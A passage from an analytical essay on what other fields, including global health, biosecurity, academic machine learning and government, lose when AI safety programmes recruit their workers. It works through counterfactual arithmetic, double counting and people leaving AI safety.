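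The surplus of aid workers extends beyond Washington and Geneva. Ethiopis Tadesse, who set up a group for laid-off aid workers in Ethiopia, estimated a year after the cuts that 70–80% of the group's roughly 2,000 people were still unemployed, according to Devex's *US aid cuts hit professionals far beyond the US*. This is only one person's impression. Unemployed aid workers also don't necessarily have the skills that health services lack; a budget specialist in Addis Ababa, for example, can't replace a radiographer in northern Uganda.

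The surplus may not last, either. Laura Wigglesworth, who had worked in the sector for 25 years, told Devex, "I've not just lost my job, I've lost my industry." If donors restore some of the funding in five years, health organisations will need experienced people again, and those who have retrained for AI safety may not come back. W can therefore be low when someone moves and rise later, and a calculation that applies this year's job market to a whole career would leave out the later rise.

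### Biosecurity

Biosecurity is much smaller. 80,000 Hours estimated that only 96 of the most engaged effective altruists worked on it in 2019. That count leaves out most of the people who study dangerous pathogens in universities, public health agencies and armed forces. But the commenter who thought global health workers were easy to replace did not think so of biosecurity workers, because most biosecurity workers outside the movement focus on different problems.

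Biosecurity is unusual because a recruit can move to an AI organisation and keep working on biosecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI for dangerous capabilities, has a team for chemical and biological risks. AISI's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, a job advertisement that closed in September 2026, lists virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts among the team's members. *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* has advertised similar jobs at companies. Gray Swan wanted a head of biology to test whether people could misuse AI systems to cause biological harm, and Anthropic wanted a research manager for biological safety.

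How much of their old work a biosecurity researcher can continue depends on what that work was. The AISI post involves testing AI models that design proteins, judging whether the designs would work in a laboratory, and finding out whether safeguards can prevent misuse. Someone who studied how an attacker might modify a virus could continue much of their old work, but someone who developed vaccines or monitored sewage for new infections would have to give up nearly all of theirs, even though their new job title might still include the word "biosecurity".

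Suppose a researcher does 10 units of good a year for biosecurity, 4 by assessing threats and 6 by improving the detection of outbreaks. After moving to an AI organisation, they still do 3 units of threat assessment, and a successor in the old post does 5 units:

10 − 5 − 3 = 2 units lost

If nobody fills the old post, biosecurity loses 7. If the researcher had worked only on detection, and so continued none of that work, biosecurity would lose 5 if the successor fills the post and 10 if nobody does.

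The 3 units must appear only once in the calculation. If the value of the new job, S, already includes the lower risk of biological attack, then the loss to biosecurity is 5, not 2. A programme that counted the threat assessment as a gain to AI safety, and again as a reduction in the loss to biosecurity, would overstate the benefit of the move by 3 units.

### Academic machine learning

A university loses a new PhD graduate to AI safety only if that person would otherwise have stayed. Most don't. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a survey of departments in the United States and Canada to show where new AI PhDs went:

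| First job of new AI PhDs | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 145 |
| Government | 3 | 9 |
| Total in these sectors | 362 | 442 |

Industry's share of this total fell from 77% to 65%, although the number of people it hired hardly changed. Academia took 66 of the 80 extra graduates, so Stanford HAI's summary exaggerates slightly when it gives academia all of the growth. Stanford HAI uses the figures to challenge the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. But the figures cover only first jobs, and some of the academic jobs are presumably temporary research posts whose holders may later leave for industry.

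If a programme recruited 100 typical graduates from the class of 2024, universities would lose about 32 of them, companies 63 and government 2. The other three would have been self-employed, unemployed or in some other work. Counting all 100 as academics would overstate the loss to universities about threefold. But people who apply to AI safety programmes may not be typical. They could be more interested in research for its own sake, in which case more of them would have stayed in academia, or they could already have wanted to join a safety team at an AI company.

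*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that among academic researchers, young, highly cited people at leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. Their research then tended to become less novel and less influential. So a talented young academic who joins a safety organisation might otherwise have soon left for industry and done less original work there. The study doesn't prove that industry caused the decline, because companies may hire people just after their best work and may also let them publish less of their work.

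Professors are harder to replace than recent graduates, mainly because of the people they supervise. A department can usually find someone else to teach an introductory course, but a doctoral student halfway through a thesis may have nobody else nearby who understands it. If a professor leaves five students and each finishes a year late, the students lose five years of work in total. Counting only the professor's own papers would leave out this loss. Demand for teaching is also growing. The number of people completing master's degrees in AI software and related subjects in the United States rose by 17% between 2023 and 2024.

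### Safety research that academics already do

Some academic work contributes to AI safety even if the researchers have never thought of it that way. Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that academics in neighbouring subjects could be contributing, very roughly, at least as much as everyone in effective altruism who worked on safety. Leech was a PhD student at the time and declared this as a conflict of interest. In its simplest example of a student programme, CAIS gave a value of zero to the research that students would otherwise have done.

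Academics work on robustness, for example, because a system that breaks whenever its input contains a little noise isn't much use. Such a system is also unsafe. Leech estimated the relevant share of academic AI research with this formula:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and CS is the part of that research that also helps make current systems safe. S is the share that aims directly at making current systems safe. SL is the part of this short-term safety work, CS and S together, that would also help control much more advanced AI. Leech then discounted the relevant academic work by 80%, so a unit of it counted for a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed directly at advanced AI.

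Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. With 90,000 academics and invented values of 80% for C, 10% for CS, 5% for S and 20% for SL, the calculation is:

0.8 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.026

90,000 × 0.026 × 0.2 = 468

Academia would then contribute as much as 468 full-time safety researchers. For comparison, Leech cited a review of safety research in 2019 that included about 110 AI researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism.

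One commenter thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the two groups, but thought the discount should probably be much larger. The commenter believed that the hardest problems in aligning advanced AI need people who are trying to solve them, and that dedicated researchers did about 70% of the valuable work. The commenter also noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, and two from dedicated researchers in recent years that seemed more significant than any of the nine. Leech replied that the nine were only those that came to mind.

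The disagreement makes little difference to the estimated loss when one academic leaves. Leech's model gives academia a large total because academia has so many people. In the example above, an average academic's year is worth 0.026 × 0.2, or about 0.5%, of a dedicated safety researcher's. If dedicated researchers do 70% of the work and there are 110 of them, the figure is about 0.05%. CAIS's figure of zero is a good approximation in both cases if safety is the only benefit counted.

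But safety programmes attract people who already study robustness or the inner workings of neural networks, rather than average academics, and all of that research may be relevant to safety. Under Leech's discount, a year of it is worth 0.2 years of dedicated safety research, so each year such a person spends on safety instead adds 0.8 years, not 1. Ignoring their old work would overstate the gain by a quarter.

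The loss could be larger if the person is senior. Leech saw experienced supervisors as one of academia's main advantages, because safety organisations had too few people who could guide beginners. The commenter doubted that this helped much, because most safety researchers in universities seemed to have supervisors without good ideas about the long-term problem. If so, supervisors with good ideas are rare, and taking one out of a university could reduce the supply of future safety researchers. A safety organisation might make better use of that supervisor, but only if it also gives them students.

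### Government

Government loses some people to AI safety and gains others through it. The IAPS fellowship recruits partly from diplomats and military officers, while the Horizon Fellowship places technical experts in government. A fair assessment of field-building's effect on government would count both the people who leave and those who join.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a staff of about 100 from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ lost a senior specialist when he moved, but he stayed within the British government. In its biology job advertisement, AISI also welcomes experience at public health bodies, so a health agency could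 lose a virologist to it without anyone leaving the civil service.

AISI pays well by the standards of British public research, although AI companies pay far more:

| Employer | Pay |
|---|---|
| Research post at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI | £45,505–£51,465 |
| AISI, most offers | £65,000–£145,000 |
| US federal government | Up to about $250,000 |
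| AI companies, for some of the people AISI hired | Millions of dollars |

The first figure comes from a two-year post that The Alan Turing Institute advertised in June 2026, and the US government figure comes from America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. AISI's lowest offer is at least £13,500 higher than the Turing Institute's. AISI can offer this much because it adds a "technical allowance" to the basic salary. At the lowest level, the basic salary is £39,850 and the allowance is at least £25,150. Another department that can't pay the allowance would have trouble keeping a specialist whom AISI wants, or replacing them with someone equally good.

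Many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times. That is a large personal sacrifice, but the world didn't necessarily lose millions of dollars' worth of good. If someone would have earned $2 million a year improving advertisements and given away a tenth, the main loss is $200,000 a year in donations. If they would have worked on an AI company's safety team, the loss falls mostly on AI safety itself.

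At least two of AISI's senior staff came from safety or governance work at AI companies. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming AISI's chief technology officer in 2023 (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI and at first saw the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving calls this "a bad take" because there was much more scope for independent research than Irving had expected.

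Irving is leaving AISI, for family reasons, to start a non-profit that will work on alignment research. AISI is losing its chief scientist, though Irving will continue to advise it and will remain in AI safety. Irving still thinks governments have a critical part to play and is encouraging experienced research directors to apply to be the next chief scientist. If the person hired comes from a company's safety team, that team will have a vacancy.

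Replacing an AI specialist is probably harder in the United States. CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), AISI's American counterpart, has advertised technical posts under a direct-hire power that its parent agency has because of a "severe shortage of candidates". The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that most of the experts the US government would need in an AI crisis work outside it, and that its own teams are typically small and overextended. CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, according to the New York Times, which would pay for 40 people at $250,000 each if none of it went on computing. AISI has £360 million in backing, though the two sums may cover different periods.

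CAISI's team is so small that one departure removes a noticeable share of the government's expertise. A fellowship that recruits a specialist from CAISI to write policy papers could easily do harm even if AI safety matters most, because the specialist was already working on it. Recruiting a generalist from a department of thousands might do almost no damage.

Juliana Grant, the public health worker moving into AI safety, reports that several people in the field told her former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work. She heard this in general conversation and about particular projects, but never about a specific job. She thinks it is wrong about public health.

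This possible prejudice mostly affects S and the chance of being hired, so it makes resigning before finding a post especially risky for officials. But at least some organisations seem to value government experience. The AI Security Institute lists the prime minister's office and the national security community among the places its policy and operations staff have worked.

### Counting moves in both directions

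Suppose ten people move from cause A to cause B and another ten move from B to A. If each cause has a programme that counts everyone it brings in, the two programmes will report a combined gain of twenty people, although both causes have as many workers as before.

The moves may still have done some good, because people may have found work that suits them better. Suppose that the two causes are equally important, and that everyone did 5 units of good a year before moving and does 6 afterwards:

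Reported gain: 20 × 6 = 120 units a year

True gain: 20 × (6 − 5) = 20 units a year

The programmes have overstated their effect by a factor of six. If nobody's fit had improved, they would have reported 100 units a year and achieved nothing. If people had left behind useful experience and each done only 4 units a year in their new jobs, the programmes would have reported 80 units while the world lost 20 units.

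Retraining also reduces the gain. If each person spends six months learning the new field and does nothing useful in that time, the twenty lose 50 units. At a gain of 20 units a year, they need two and a half years to make up the loss.

Ranking one cause above the other doesn't help. Someone who counts work in B at ten times its value would get:

Reported gain: 10 × 6 × 10 + 10 × 6 = 660

True gain: 10 × (6 − 5) × 10 + 10 × (6 − 5) = 110

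The reported figure is still six times too high. A filled all its vacancies with people from B, so B's programme also can't use the filled vacancies to argue that A lost nothing.

Charities have the same problem when they compete for money. The Center for Global Development compares them with Pepsi, whose shareholders benefit when it wins a customer from Coca-Cola, even if people drink no more cola than before. But when a charity wins a grant that would otherwise have gone to an equally capable charity, it does almost no additional good.

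Recruiters for other causes don't seem to subtract what AI safety loses, either. Basnak and Snowden reduced the roughly $430 million their grantees had raised in two years to the equivalent of about $160 million, to allow for the quality of the charities and for what donors would probably have given anyway. They gave no such adjustment for people who had changed careers. They had only recently begun to fund careers work and thought it was too early to judge the results, so the omission may be due to inexperience rather than policy.

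Movement between the causes is probably much less even than in the example. Basnak and Snowden's programme spent about $3.5 million on talent for global health and animal welfare between its launch in 2022 and March 2025. The same funder's AI-focused capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025 alone. Not all of that paid for recruitment, but the difference is so large that far more people are presumably moving into AI safety than out of it. If ten people enter for every one who leaves, double counting is a small error, much smaller than leaving out the loss to the other causes.

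### People who leave AI safety

Documented moves out of AI safety are rare, partly because few people have looked for them. The clearest cases are MATS alumni who went into building AI rather than another cause. Richards, summarising the 2024 survey, reports that one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities. MATS later listed three such alumni, including two who had answered too late to be counted in the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was helping to start companies meant to improve safety.

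Only one of the three seems to have left safety work completely, but the count depends on how leaving is defined. A broad definition would include the person who divides their time between alignment and pretraining, while a narrow one might exclude anyone who still hopes to make AI safer.

Moves from AI safety to other causes are harder to find. In *Habiba's Shortform*, Habiba announced leaving 80,000 Hours to join a charity incubator's summer 2023 programme, which focused on biosecurity and global health. 80,000 Hours concentrated less on AI then than it has since 2025, so this was only partly a move out of AI safety. The incubator, now called AIM, gained a potential founder. A full account would subtract from that gain the work Habiba would have done at 80,000 Hours beyond what a successor achieved.

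There are probably many more exits than these. MATS has had 446 fellows. If the 80% it reports as working in AI safety or security applied to all of them, about 90 would be doing something else. The figure doesn't show how many of those went back to their old fields, moved to new ones or were looking for work. Voluntary surveys are unlikely to show this either, because someone who now works in a hospital has little reason to answer one.

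Some of the people who leave AI safety return to their original fields, which reduces those fields' losses. If a physicist returns after a year with useful machine learning skills, physics may even gain overall. In such cases, a programme that counted a whole career for every recruit would overstate both the loss to the original field and the gain to AI safety.
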